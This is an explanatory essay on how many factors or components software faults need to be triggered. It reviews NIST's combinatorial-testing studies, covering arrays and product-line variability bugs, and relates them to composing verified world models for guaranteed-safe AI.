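# Empirical evidence on how many components a composition fault involves

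## What it means for a fault to involve several components

A composition fault is a defect that appears only when someone combines two or more parts that each work acceptably alone. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) describe how such faults tend to appear in software in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An application runs for months without trouble, then fails when a customer installs it on a new mix of operating system, hardware and database, or when it processes an account with an unusual combination of values. To find these faults before release, engineers have to decide how many parts or conditions to vary together, because the number of possible combinations grows too quickly to test them all. Researchers have therefore used records of real failures to count how many conditions each one needed. Those counts are now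 relevant to a newer problem in AI safety, which is how to prove an AI system safe against a mathematical model of the world that engineers assemble from separately built pieces.

### A failure that needs two conditions

NIST's standard illustration is a program that reads a pressure and a volume. In outline it does this:

```
if pressure < 10:
    if volume > 300:  run the faulty lines
    otherwise:        run correct lines
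otherwise:            do something else
```

Suppose a tester checks each condition separately. With pressure at 5 and volume at 100, the program enters the outer branch and runs correct code. With pressure at 50 and volume at 400, it never reaches the inner check. Both tests pass, although one used a low pressure and the other a high volume. Only a test that combines the two, such as pressure 5 and volume 400, runs the faulty lines.

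Testers distinguish between faults and failures. Following definitions from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, Kuhn and colleagues define a *fault* as a difference between the program as written and one that correctly implements the specification, and a *failure* as a result that differs from the correct one. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure, as the lines above would if nobody ever ran the program at low pressure and high volume.

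A *factor* is anything a tester can set, such as an input like pressure, an option like the choice of browser, or a condition of the environment. Many papers call it a parameter or variable. A *component* is a part of a system or model that is built and checked separately. Pressure and volume are two factors, but the faulty lines are inside one program, so the example shows a failure with two conditions and, strictly, no composition fault. It is easy to treat two factors as two components, and much of the later argument depends on whether doing so is legitimate.

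### Counting the conditions

The *interaction strength* of a failure, written *t*, is the smallest number of factor settings that together trigger it. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) called this the failure-triggering fault interaction (FTFI) number in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, and explained it with a microwave oven. The oven's control module fails when the user sets the power to High and the time to 20 minutes. Both settings are needed and no others are, so the strength is 2. Adding thirty buttons to the oven would not change the strength if their positions didn't affect the failure. If the module failed at 20 minutes at any power level, the strength would be 1.

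A fault's strength is the smallest number of settings that together trigger it, which may be fewer than a bug report lists. A user who writes that the oven failed on High, at 20 minutes, with the child lock on, has listed three settings, but the strength is 3 only if the failure goes away when the lock is off.

Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, a set of NIST slides, builds up the pressure example one condition at a time. If the program failed whenever pressure was below 10, the strength would be 1, and a tester who tried every value of every factor would find the fault. The version with pressure and volume has strength 2, so the tester needs to try every pair of values. If the failure also requires velocity to equal 5, the strength is 3, and a tester can try every pair and still miss it. The slides also give a less artificial case of strength 2 from NIST's work on medical devices,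 in which a failure occurred when the altitude adjustment was 0 metres and the flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute.

A *t-way combination* is one choice of values for *t* factors, so "High and 20 minutes" is a 2-way combination. In NIST's example of five factors with two values each, there are ten ways to pick two factors and four ways to set each pair, which makes 40 two-way combinations. For *n* factors with *v* values each, the number of *t*-way combinations is C(*n*, *t*) × *v*^*t*, where C(*n*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* factors out of *n*.

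### Covering every pair in ten tests

A tester can vary a system's inputs or its configuration. In configuration testing, the tester writes one suite of tests and runs it on each chosen configuration. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of telephone software that has to work with several call types, billing methods, kinds of network access and billing servers. In input testing, each chosen combination of inputs is a test. A word processor with ten text effects, each on or off, has 1,024 possible settings, but 13 tests are enough to include every 3-way combination of effects. Testers can also run the input tests on every configuration.

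A composition fault may well depend on both particular components and particular input. For example, a browser and a database could clash only when a customer's name exceeds a certain length. That failure would involve two components and three factors, because the length of the name is also a factor.

The saving from 1,024 tests to 13 comes from a *covering array*, a set of tests in which every *t*-way combination appears at least once. NIST's smallest worked example is a configuration problem, and in it the settings really are components. An application has to run on platforms made of an operating system (three choices), a browser (two), a network protocol (two), a processor (two) and a database (three). That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 possible platforms. These ten include every pair:

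| Test | Operating system | Browser | Protocol | Processor | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Windows XP | Internet Explorer | IPv4 | Intel | MySQL |
| 2 | Windows XP | Firefox | IPv6 | AMD | Sybase |
| 3 | Windows XP | Internet Explorer | IPv6 | Intel | Oracle |
| 4 | OS X | Firefox | IPv4 | AMD | MySQL |
| 5 | OS X | Internet Explorer | IPv4 | Intel | Sybase |
| 6 | OS X | Firefox | IPv4 | Intel | Oracle |
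| 7 | Red Hat Linux | Internet Explorer | IPv6 | AMD | MySQL |
| 8 | Red Hat Linux | Firefox | IPv4 | Intel | Sybase |
| 9 | Red Hat Linux | Firefox | IPv4 | AMD | Oracle |
| 10 | OS X | Firefox | IPv6 | AMD | Oracle |

Each test uses a single platform and so covers ten of the 57 different pairs of components. Covering all 57 takes at least nine tests, because the three operating systems and three databases alone form nine pairs, and each test can include only one of those.

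No test in the array combines Windows XP, Firefox and Intel. XP and Firefox appear together in test 2, XP and Intel in test 1, and Firefox and Intel in test 6, so the array covers all three pairs, but its ten tests would miss a fault that requires all three components. Covering every 3-way combination takes 18 tests, and covering every 4-way combination takes 36. Covering every 5-way combination takes all 72 possible tests, since there are only five factors.

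In real systems, some components cannot be used together. Internet Explorer does not run on OS X or Linux, so tests 5 and 7 are impossible. The tester cannot just delete them, because test 7 is the only one that pairs Linux with IPv6. If the tester specifies this restriction from the start, NIST's tool finds a valid array of nine tests.

The saving is modest on a problem this small but becomes enormous as factors are added, because the number of tests grows roughly as *v*^*t* log *n*. That is steep growth with the interaction strength *t* but very slow growth with the number of factors *n*. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a control panel with 34 on-off switches, which has about 17 billion settings. Just 33 tests cover all the 3-way combinations, and 85 cover all the 4-way ones.

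If no fault in a system needs more than *t* factors to trigger it, a covering array of strength *t* will trigger every fault, so the testing is in effect exhaustive. Kuhn and colleagues called this *pseudo-exhaustive testing* in the 2004 paper. They said that each factor must have a small set of distinct values, or ranges that the tester can treat as equivalent, and that the software must not depend on complicated sequences of events. They also conceded that nobody can know in advance what strength a given system requires, and proposed relying on experience instead. If a long record of failures in one type of application never showed a strength above four, they suggested, testers of such applications might cover combinations of up to five factors.

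### World models built from parts

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the approach as needing a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world; a *safety specification*, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it does not. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because tests can miss failures. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so even a flawless proof can certify a dangerous system if the model omits something important. Dalrymple and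 colleagues therefore require the model to cover every potential effect that bears on the specification and to represent its own uncertainty.

Few people expect to write such a model in one piece. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using approximate models as modules of one another, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds tools for this kind of work. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding document, wanted models from different fields to connect, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change demand in a power grid model. The current version of the plan, by Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, includes operators for composing models and raises the prospect of one team building on another's verified component. Such reuse can introduce composition faults. A grid model fitted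 to ordinary years could be accurate by itself but wrong when connected to a model of an epidemic that keeps everybody at home, even though both models passed their own checks. A library of 50 components contains 1,225 pairs, 19,600 groups of three and almost 16 million groups of six, so it would help a great deal to know that checking small groups is enough to find these faults.

### Three answers, and where they part

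According to NIST, small combinations of factors account for nearly all failures. Its original studies found no failure that needed more than six factors, and its *Combinatorial testing* page, updated in June 2025, reports that nobody has found one since. Researchers who study product lines, which are families of programs that share code and differ in which features a user switches on, argue that testing pairs of features, or samples that take even less effort, catches most faults. Abal, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Variability Bugs in Highly-Configurable Systems*, traced many bugs in Linux and three other systems to a disabled feature, and suggested testing configurations with one feature disabled at a time. Specialists in critical systems argue that counts of past failures cannot support a guarantee. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based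 Systems*, observed that the most critical software usually comes without a rigorous demonstration that it is dependable enough.

Part of the disagreement is over how many bugs a tester can accept missing. In their 2010 guide, Kuhn and colleagues rule out relying on pairwise testing for mission-critical software because it may miss 10 to 40 percent of bugs or more. For someone testing an operating system with thousands of options, finding most bugs with relatively little effort is still worthwhile. A proof of safety sets a much stricter standard. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple described code that must be provably correct in all cases, not only in test cases. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* page, even testing every 4-way to 6-way combination does not guarantee finding all defects.

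The three groups also count different things. NIST counts the conditions that trigger a failure, many of which are inputs to a single program. Product-line researchers count features, which may be a few lines of code scattered over many files. A component of a world model would be a whole model with its own assumptions. In principle, two settings can trigger a fault whose cause spans five components, and six settings can trigger a fault inside a single component, so a low interaction strength does not directly imply a small number of components.

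It is also unclear how much we learn when a small group of components passes a test. The grid and epidemic models could run together a thousand times without a lockdown occurring, and when one did occur, somebody would still have to recognise that the predicted demand was wrong. Every count also comes from systems that people had already built and seen fail. NIST's founding studies drew on medical devices, a browser, a web server and a NASA data system, and Kuhn and colleagues wrote in 2004 that judging whether the method suits other classes of software would take many more studies.

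## The case that six or fewer factors are enough

Kuhn, Kacker, Lei and their collaborators argue that covering every combination of four to six factors will trigger nearly every fault in most software, at a price companies can afford. They support this with counts, from real failure records, of how many factors each failure involved, and with an explanation of why those counts are so low. The testing method they wanted to justify was already well established when they started counting.

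### Pairwise testing before anyone had counted

Pairwise testing comes from the design of experiments, a branch of statistics with roots in trials of crops and fertilizers. To learn how several factors affect a yield, an experimenter can arrange the trials as an *orthogonal array*, a table in which every pair of settings appears equally often. For three on-off switches, the four trials 000, 011, 101 and 110 are enough, because any two columns contain 00, 01, 10 and 11 exactly once each.

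In *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, Kuhn and Reilly (2002) think Mandl was probably the first to choose software inputs this way. In 1985 Mandl used such arrays to pick data types for testing Ada compilers. Tatsumi and colleagues at Fujitsu followed in 1987, and Brownlie and colleagues applied the method to AT&T's StarMail software in 1992.

Software testing doesn't need every combination to appear equally often. Crop yields vary from plot to plot, but a program usually either gives the right result or doesn't, so one run of a bad combination can be enough to expose it. Kuhn (2016), in *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, adds that programs have many more factors than a typical experiment, and that combinations of factors change which path the program takes instead of pushing a result up or down. Covering arrays drop the equal-frequency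 requirement. Unlike orthogonal arrays, they exist for any set of factors and values, and they are never larger than orthogonal arrays. In 1997 Cohen, Dalal, Fredman and Patton described AETG, a tool that builds covering arrays. For a system with 20 inputs and ten values for each, AETG could cover every pair of values in 180 tests.

Engineers had some evidence that testing pairs of factors worked, but little about which bugs it missed. Smith, Feather and Muscettola tried it on the software that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. By Kuhn and Reilly's account, it caught 88 percent of the bugs that affected whether the planner found a workable plan, but only half of the bugs in the interface to its engine. Smith and colleagues guessed that returns would diminish at some small number of factors, but they didn't test beyond pairs. According to Kuhn and colleagues, when NIST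 took up the question in 1999, nobody had studied how many factors real failures involve.

### Counting conditions in real failures

NIST started with medical devices. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn (2001) read the US Food and Drug Administration's records of devices that manufacturers had recalled between 1983 and 1997, including insulin pumps, pacemakers and ultrasound scanners. Software was at fault in 383 recalls, and 342 of these were described well enough to identify the type of fault. None of these failures had killed or seriously injured anyone. Only 109 of the 342 descriptions were detailed enough to show how many conditions the failure needed.

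A single condition was enough for 66 percent of the 109 failures, and all but three needed at most two. The published percentages imply that two of those three needed three conditions and the last needed four. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker, Lei and colleagues, 2009) reports that the four-condition failure occurred when the device had administered a demand dose, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. Tests that cover only pairs would probably miss this failure.

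NIST's papers give slightly different figures for this sample. Kuhn and Reilly reported in 2002 that testing every pair would have caught 98 percent of the 109 faults, while Kuhn and colleagues put it at 97 percent in 2004. The count was 106 faults, or 97.2 percent, so the lower figure is right.

Kuhn and Reilly studied reports from the public bug databases of two open-source projects, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. They took all 194 Mozilla reports that the developers had marked as verified, fixed and critical, and 171 reports from an older Apache database. They read each description and counted the conditions. For example, one Mozilla report described a subscription window that stayed blank until the user typed a search term. They counted one condition, opening the window.

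| Conditions needed | Mozilla (%) | Apache (%) | Mozilla, cumulative (%) | Apache, cumulative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6 | 41.7 | 28.6 | 41.7 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 28.6 | 76.1 | 70.3 |
| 3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 95.0 | 89.3 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 97.2 | 96.4 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 99.4 | 96.4 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The figure of six comes from the bottom row, which represents very few reports: about one from Mozilla and six from Apache. Some of these may have needed fewer than six conditions. Apache users often listed a whole set of configuration settings, and when Kuhn and Reilly couldn't tell whether a setting mattered, they assumed that it did. (They also warned of errors in the other direction, and some reports were too vague to classify.)

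In 2004 Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a much larger system, which NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was still developing to store and analyse scientific data. One condition was enough to cause 67 percent of the failures, two were enough for 93 percent and three for 98 percent, and none needed more than four. The medical, Mozilla, Apache and NASA samples together contain about 800 reports, of which roughly eleven describe failures that needed more than four conditions.

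Kuhn and colleagues did not find that the faults surviving into finished products needed rarer combinations. The medical devices were finished products, yet their failures needed fewer conditions than those of the browser and the server, which were both still in development. Two notorious failures had an interaction strength of 1. The Ariane 5 rocket disaster required only a horizontal velocity higher than the Ariane 4 had reached. On the USS Yorktown, a US Navy cruiser, a zero in one database field crashed the local network and disabled the ship. By contrast, the critical processes of the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, which Kuhn and colleagues also mention, deadlocked after a complicated series of events.

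The 2010 guide adds figures from three more sources. The table shows them next to the medical and NASA results, as the cumulative percentage of failures that needed at most the given number of conditions:

| Data set | Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | |
| NASA data system | 329 reports | 67 | 93 | 98 | 100 | |
| Network security | size not given | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 |
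| Aircraft collision avoidance | 41 faulty versions | not given | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 |
| Denial-of-service flaws | 3,045 flaws | 93 | 99 | 100 | | |

NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a web page listing the data's sources, credits the network security figures to a 2006 dissertation by Bell. It also notes that researchers planted the errors in the collision avoidance software. That row is therefore weak evidence about the mistakes programmers make. The denial-of-service flaws, which let an attacker stop a system from responding, come from a US government database of security vulnerabilities. They are by far the largest sample but represent one kind of failure, so Kuhn and colleagues kept them separate from the rest.

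Of the naturally occurring failures in the table, the network security ones are the hardest to detect. Fewer than one in five needed only a single condition, and 13 percent would have escaped tests of every 3-way combination. The case for six factors still holds, because it depends on where the curves reach 100 percent and not on how steeply they begin. But anyone who saw only the medical data would badly underestimate the test strength that network software needs.

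### Looking for a seventh factor

By 2016 NIST had ten data sets. Kuhn's slides add two from the MySQL database, a second from Apache, one from NeoKylin, a Chinese Linux-based operating system, and one from a system labelled only DSCS. The slides show these as curves, without sample sizes. *A Case Study on Robustness Fault Characteristics for Combinatorial Testing* (Fögen and Lichter, 2018) gives one of the missing sample sizes, reporting that Ratliff and colleagues classified 242 MySQL bug reports. It also mentions a separate study of Apache and MySQL by Cotroneo and colleagues. Fögen and Lichter, who work at RWTH Aachen University and not at NIST, reviewed the published studies and also found no failure that needed more than six values.

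The limit appears to have held since then. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker (2019), in *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*, presented the same ten data sets and again reported no faults involving more than six factors. NIST now tells users of its testing tool that faults needing seven or more factors "appear to be extremely rare". *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (October 2026) still cited the familiar proportions, in which covering pairs can detect over 70 percent of faults, covering triples about 90 percent, and covering combinations of six nearly all.

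The only exceptions seem to be artificial. *Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2014) describes a test program with planted faults that involved up to nine factors. A set of tests that covered every 5-way combination still caught them all. This can happen because every test sets all the factors at once, so it also includes many larger combinations. With on-off switches, for example, 85 random tests have about a 74 percent chance of including any given 6-way combination. Tests chosen to cover every 4-way or 5-way combination therefore give some protection against faults that involve more factors, but no guarantee.

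In *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016) compared simple bugs, which are often easy to reproduce, with Mandelbugs, which depend on at least one indirect factor and are much harder to reproduce. Their analysis suggests that Mandelbugs have a higher interaction strength. Kacker et al. still expect combinatorial testing to find these bugs, as long as the indirect factors are present during the test. If a fault appears only when a disk is nearly full, a covering array that leaves out disk space can miss it at any strength.

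### Why failures might need so few conditions

The failure records are more convincing if something explains the pattern, and Kuhn and colleagues looked for an explanation in the structure of programs. Branches, such as the checks on pressure and volume in NIST's standard example, determine which path a program takes. If few branches depend on many variables, few faults should need many variables to trigger them.

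To check, they used a report on the testing of avionics software, which covered five airborne systems in two aircraft models. They counted the variables in all 7,685 expressions that controlled an "if" or a "while" statement:

| Variables in the expression | Expressions | Cumulative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,691 | 74.1 |
| 2 | 1,509 | 93.7 |
| 3 | 344 | 98.2 |
| 4 | 91 | 99.3 |
| 5 | 23 | 99.6 |
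| 6 | 8 | 99.8 |
| 7 or more | 19 | 100.0 |

The first three figures, 74, 94 and 98 percent, are close to the 67, 93 and 98 percent from the NASA data system. Most of the other failure curves start lower. Kuhn and colleagues suggest this is because testers and users find the easy faults first. Each time a developer fixes a fault that needs only one condition, the remaining faults need more conditions on average. The NASA reports came from early in development, before developers had fixed many of the easy faults.

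This explanation fits some of the data better than the rest. Kuhn and colleagues write that the other samples came from software already in use, but the same guide lists the browser and the server as development or beta releases. The medical devices were in use, yet their curve is almost as high as NASA's. Kuhn and Reilly offered another possible reason for the differences, that the browser and the server were larger and more complex than most of the medical devices.

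Nested branches could also account for part of the gap. In the pressure example, the outer branch checks only pressure and the inner one checks only volume. In the avionics count, these would be two expressions with one variable each, yet the fault they lead to has an interaction strength of 2. The number of variables in a branch is therefore only a minimum, because a fault inside nested branches can depend on more conditions than any one of them checks. Nineteen of the avionics expressions have seven or more variables, and one of them has 19, so real programs contain branches on which a stronger fault could depend.

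### How testing changes the mix of faults

Kacker and Kuhn (2016) turned this explanation into a mathematical model in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*. They start from two assumptions that they consider reasonable on the evidence, one about how many conditions a program's branches have and one about the proportion of *t*-way combinations that testing has already covered. They report that the model closely reproduces the observed fault distributions. At each strength, the model also has the basic exponential model of reliability as a special case, in which each unit of testing reduces the number of remaining faults by a constant proportion.

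A simplified version with random tests shows the mechanism. Suppose each factor has *v* values. A random test has one chance in *v*^*t* of including the particular combination that triggers a *t*-way fault. If developers fix a fault the first time a test triggers it, the expected number of *t*-way faults left after *N* tests is

F(*t*, *N*) = F(*t*, 0) × (1 − 1/*v*^*t*)^*N*

With four values per factor, each test removes a quarter of the remaining 1-way faults, but only one in 256 of the 4-way ones. Take a program with 1,000 faults, give them the same distribution as the avionics branches, treat the two strongest as 7-way, and run ten random tests:

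| Strength | Faults at the start | Faults left | Cumulative share of those left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 741 | 42 | 21 |
| 2 | 196 | 103 | 72 |
| 3 | 45 | 38 | 91 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 97 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 99 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 100 |

Ten tests are enough to turn a curve like NASA's into one that lies between the Mozilla and network security curves (29, 76, 95 and 97 percent for Mozilla; 17, 62, 87 and 98 for network security). The numbers of tests and values are arbitrary, so the close match is partly luck. But the example shows that the same starting distribution can produce quite different failure records, depending on how much testing came before.

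By the same arithmetic, only about four of the 1,000 faults would remain after 1,000 random tests, and nearly half of those would need seven factors. This hardly matters for finding most of the bugs in a program, but it matters much more for software that has already been through years of testing, because the explanation that makes low counts unsurprising also predicts that the last few faults will be ones that need many factors. How quickly testing reaches that point depends on the two faults at the far end of the distribution, and 19 avionics expressions are a small sample for estimating them.

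### What it costs to cover every combination

High-strength coverage is also practical. A system with 20 inputs and ten values for each has 10^20 possible settings. In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues worked out what it would take to cover every 4-way combination instead. There are C(20, 4) = 4,845 ways to choose four inputs and 10^4 ways to set each group of four, which gives 48,450,000 combinations.

A separate test for each combination would be far too many, but every test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers one combination from each of the 4,845 groups. If no combination ever appeared twice, the tester would need 48,450,000 / 4,845 = 10,000 tests. The number of groups cancels out, so the theoretical minimum is *v*^*t*. In practice some combinations have to repeat, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the minimum by as much as two or three. They therefore suggest that about 20,000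 tests might cover all 48 million combinations. Software can generate that many tests, though writing them by hand would be impractical.

The growth rule *v*^*t* log *n* implies that a system with 400 inputs would need only about twice as many tests as one with 20, because log 400 is twice log 20. NIST reports producing test sets for more than 2,000 factors. But raising the strength by one multiplies the number of tests by roughly *v*. With ten values per input, moving from 4-way to 6-way coverage raises the minimum from 10,000 tests to a million.

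A tester who wants six-way coverage therefore has to limit the number of values per factor. Six values per factor require at least 46,656 tests, four require at least 4,096, and two require at least 64. Kuhn and colleagues also calculate how many values per factor a given number of tests allows. At best, 10,000 tests can cover 4-way combinations of factors with ten values, 5-way combinations with six values, or 6-way combinations with four.

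Kuhn's 2016 slides include a realistic case, the configuration options of an Android phone. Nine options with three to five values each, such as keyboard type and screen orientation, give 172,800 configurations. Covering all pairs of values takes 29 configurations, all triples 137, and all 4-way combinations 625. Covering all 5-way combinations takes 2,532, and all 6-way combinations 9,168, or about 5 percent of the total. That is a large reduction, but a company that has to install and run its software on each configuration might well stop at 625. In *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems*, Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues (2024) put the general reduction at 20 to 700 times, with fault detection close to that of exhaustive testing.

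### When the testing counts as exhaustive

NIST researchers have used the name "interaction rule" for two different statements. In the 2010 guide, it is the observation that most failures involve one or two factors and progressively fewer involve three or more. In Kuhn's 2016 slides, it is the conditional statement that if every fault involves at most *t* factors, then testing every *t*-way combination is pseudo-exhaustive. The conditional is nearly true by definition if the tester has chosen suitable factors and values. The uncertainty is entirely about how large *t* should be for a particular program, and only the observation provides evidence about that. Kuhn and Reilly suggested a *t* between 3 and 6, depending on how reliable the software has to be, and the 2004 paper narrowed this to between 4 and 6.

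The word "pseudo" refers mostly to the way testers group values into classes that they treat as equivalent. Choosing the classes takes some thought. Kuhn's example is a find-and-replace function, which seems to have only two inputs, the text to find and the text to replace it with. One such function overflowed when both strings were a single character long. To catch a fault like that, the tester has to treat properties of the input as factors, including the length of the string and whether it contains blanks or quotation marks. Kuhn's version has 2,592 combinations of such properties, and 19 tests cover every pair of property values. If the tester had put all short strings in one class, the tests might never have included the single-character case.

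Kuhn and Reilly set out two requirements. The first was that faults should need few conditions, and both of their samples met it. The second, which they saw as harder, was that a tester should be able to list the relevant conditions from the program's specification. In the Apache reports the same condition often appeared in several bugs, so a tester could learn which settings to vary. In the Mozilla reports almost every condition was unique, so a tester could know that three factors were enough for 95 percent of browser bugs and still not know which factors to put in the array.

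The method assumes that complicated sequences of events don't matter, so Kuhn and colleagues warned in 2004 that it might work less well for real-time software, although it could still suit subsystems within it. NIST later partly addressed this problem by extending covering arrays to the order of events. In Kuhn's example, a user can connect six devices in 720 different orders, but ten tests include every possible order of any three devices, with other connections allowed in between. These tests could catch a failure that occurs when one device starts before another has connected. They do not control exactly when each event happens, and Kuhn still lists timing as an unsolved difficulty, along with the choice of classes and the possibility of more complex interactions.

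## The case from product lines that pairs or cheaper samples catch most faults

At the end of 2015, the Linux kernel had about 16,490 features. A *feature* is functionality that you can switch on or off when building a program, such as support for a network protocol or a particular chip. Covering every combination of four to six factors, as NIST advises, is impractical for a system this large, so researchers who study product lines like this one look for smaller samples, such as ones that cover only pairs of features.

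### A bug that hides in one configuration out of four

In the C language, in which developers write most of Linux, programmers can mark lines as belonging to a feature. If the feature is off, a tool called the preprocessor removes those lines before compilation. Abal and colleagues show what can go wrong with a tiny product line that has two features, INCR and DECR. In outline:

```
x = 1
x = x + 1      (only if INCR is on)
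x = x - 1      (only if DECR is on)
print 2 / x
```

Two switches give four possible programs:

| INCR | DECR | Final value of x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 1 | prints 2 |
| on | off | 2 | prints 1 |
| on | on | 1 | prints 2 |
| off | on | 0 | crashes, division by zero |

The *presence condition* of a bug is the logical formula over features that is true in exactly the configurations where the bug occurs. Here it is "DECR and not INCR". A developer who builds the program only with every feature on or every feature off will not see the bug.

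The example is a slightly awkward fit for a composition fault, because the trouble comes from leaving a part out. DECR crashes the program by itself, and adding INCR stops the crash. The location of the defect is also debatable, since a developer could make the division handle zero, include the DECR line only when INCR is also on, or forbid users from selecting DECR without INCR. Developers make all three kinds of repair in practice. Of the 98 real bugs that Abal and colleagues studied, developers fixed 60 in the code alone and the other 38 at least partly by changing which code belongs to which feature, or which features a user may combine.

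### Ninety-eight bugs, chosen by hand

Abal and colleagues found their bugs in the change histories of four systems. The Linux history had more than 520,000 changes, so they searched by keyword, first for changes that mentioned or touched features, then for words such as "fix", "oops" and "memory leak". They read the remaining changes by hand. For each bug, they worked out the presence condition, traced the steps that led to the error and wrote a short program with the same fault. They collected 43 bugs from Linux, 23 from Apache, 18 from BusyBox, which packs standard Unix tools into one file, and 14 from Marlin, which runs 3D printers.

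A compiler would have reported 42 of the 98 bugs if someone had compiled the right configurations. A tester could not have guessed those configurations from a list of troublesome features, because 139 of the 155 features involved in the 98 bugs appear in only one bug each.

The *variability degree* of a bug is the number of distinct features in its presence condition. It can differ from the bug's interaction strength. One Apache bug has the presence condition "CROSS_COMPILE and (WIN32 or OS2)", which contains three features, so the bug's degree is 3. But switching on CROSS_COMPILE and either WIN32 or OS2 is enough to trigger it. The interaction strength is therefore 2, and any set of tests that covers all pairs will include a configuration that triggers the bug.

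Abal and colleagues report degrees, but they also chart the shapes of the presence conditions, and in that chart they reduce formulas like the Apache one to their simplest trigger. This makes it possible to recount the bugs by strength. The right-hand half of the table is that recount, not a result that Abal and colleagues published:

| Number | Bugs with this degree | Cumulative (%) | Bugs with this strength (recount) | Cumulative (%) |
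|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 42 | 41 | 42 |
| 2 | 35 | 78 | 42 | 85 |
| 3 | 17 | 95 | 11 | 96 |
| 4 | 1 | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| 5 | 4 | 100 | 4 | 100 |

Seven bugs with a degree above 2 can be triggered by only two settings. One is a memory leak in Linux, the only bug of degree 4. The kernel allocates memory for some locks if any of three features is on, and fails to release it if a fourth feature, NUMA, is on. Turning on NUMA and any one of the other three is therefore enough to cause the leak. With these seven bugs included, testing every pair of features would trigger about 85 percent of the bugs in this collection, rather than the 78 percent that their degrees suggest.

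The confusion is common enough that researchers are still trying to standardise the vocabulary. In the slides *WIFI* (short for "What is a Feature Interaction?"), Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) define the *cardinality* of an interaction as the number of features interacting, and its *formula* as the logical formula, ideally in its shortest form, that specifies the valid configurations where the interaction is present. They list six real formulas that contain an "or", including the Apache one. The formula is more useful than the cardinality because people could disagree about whether the Apache bug's cardinality is two or three, but anyone who has the formula can work out both the degree and the strength.

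Presence conditions leave out input, which NIST counts. *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, by Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues, retells a well-known example about an email system with two features, encryption and forwarding. One computer sends an encrypted message to a second, which automatically forwards it to a third. If the second computer doesn't have the third one's key, it forwards the message as plain text. The presence condition has two features, but NIST would count at least three conditions, because the missing key matters too. Product-line studies are therefore likely to report strengths a little lower than NIST would for the same bugs.

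Abal and colleagues picked bugs for their variety, so the percentages in the table don't estimate how bugs in Linux are distributed. They write that statistical conclusions about the wider population would be unsound, and they print the numbers in grey as a reminder. Nearly all the Linux bugs come from an earlier study, Abal, Brabrand and Wąsowski's *42 Variability Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2014), in which they stopped collecting once the sample was diverse enough to answer their questions.

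The method probably also favours simple bugs. Somebody had to notice and fix a bug before it could enter the collection, and the researchers gave low priority to very complicated fixes. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code*, later ran an automatic tool on the same collection and found 17 unlisted interaction bugs, some of high degree.

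### Switching off one feature at a time

Linux developers have a ready-made configuration that switches on as many features as possible. Testing only configurations like that would catch 49 of the 98 bugs, because the other 49 occur only when at least one feature is off.

Turning off a feature causes a fault when it removes something that other code still uses. In one Linux bug, an encryption function was defined only when a certain feature was on, but code in another file always called it, so the program didn't build with the feature off. Undefined functions and undeclared names account for 23 of the 98 bugs.

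Abal and colleagues therefore propose *one-disabled* testing, in which each configuration turns off one feature and leaves the rest on. This takes at most as many configurations as there are features. In the INCR and DECR program, the configuration with only INCR off triggers the crash. Across the collection, the rule would catch 94 of the 98 bugs. They first suggested it after studying Linux, so it could have been tailored to Linux bugs, but it would also catch 53 of the 55 bugs in the three systems they added later.

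One-disabled testing catches more than the 83 bugs that covering every pair is guaranteed to catch. Almost every feature is on in each test, so the tests include large combinations of enabled features and catch two of the four bugs that need five settings. However, they miss one bug that covering every pair would catch, because it appears only when two particular features are both off, and one-disabled testing never includes that combination.

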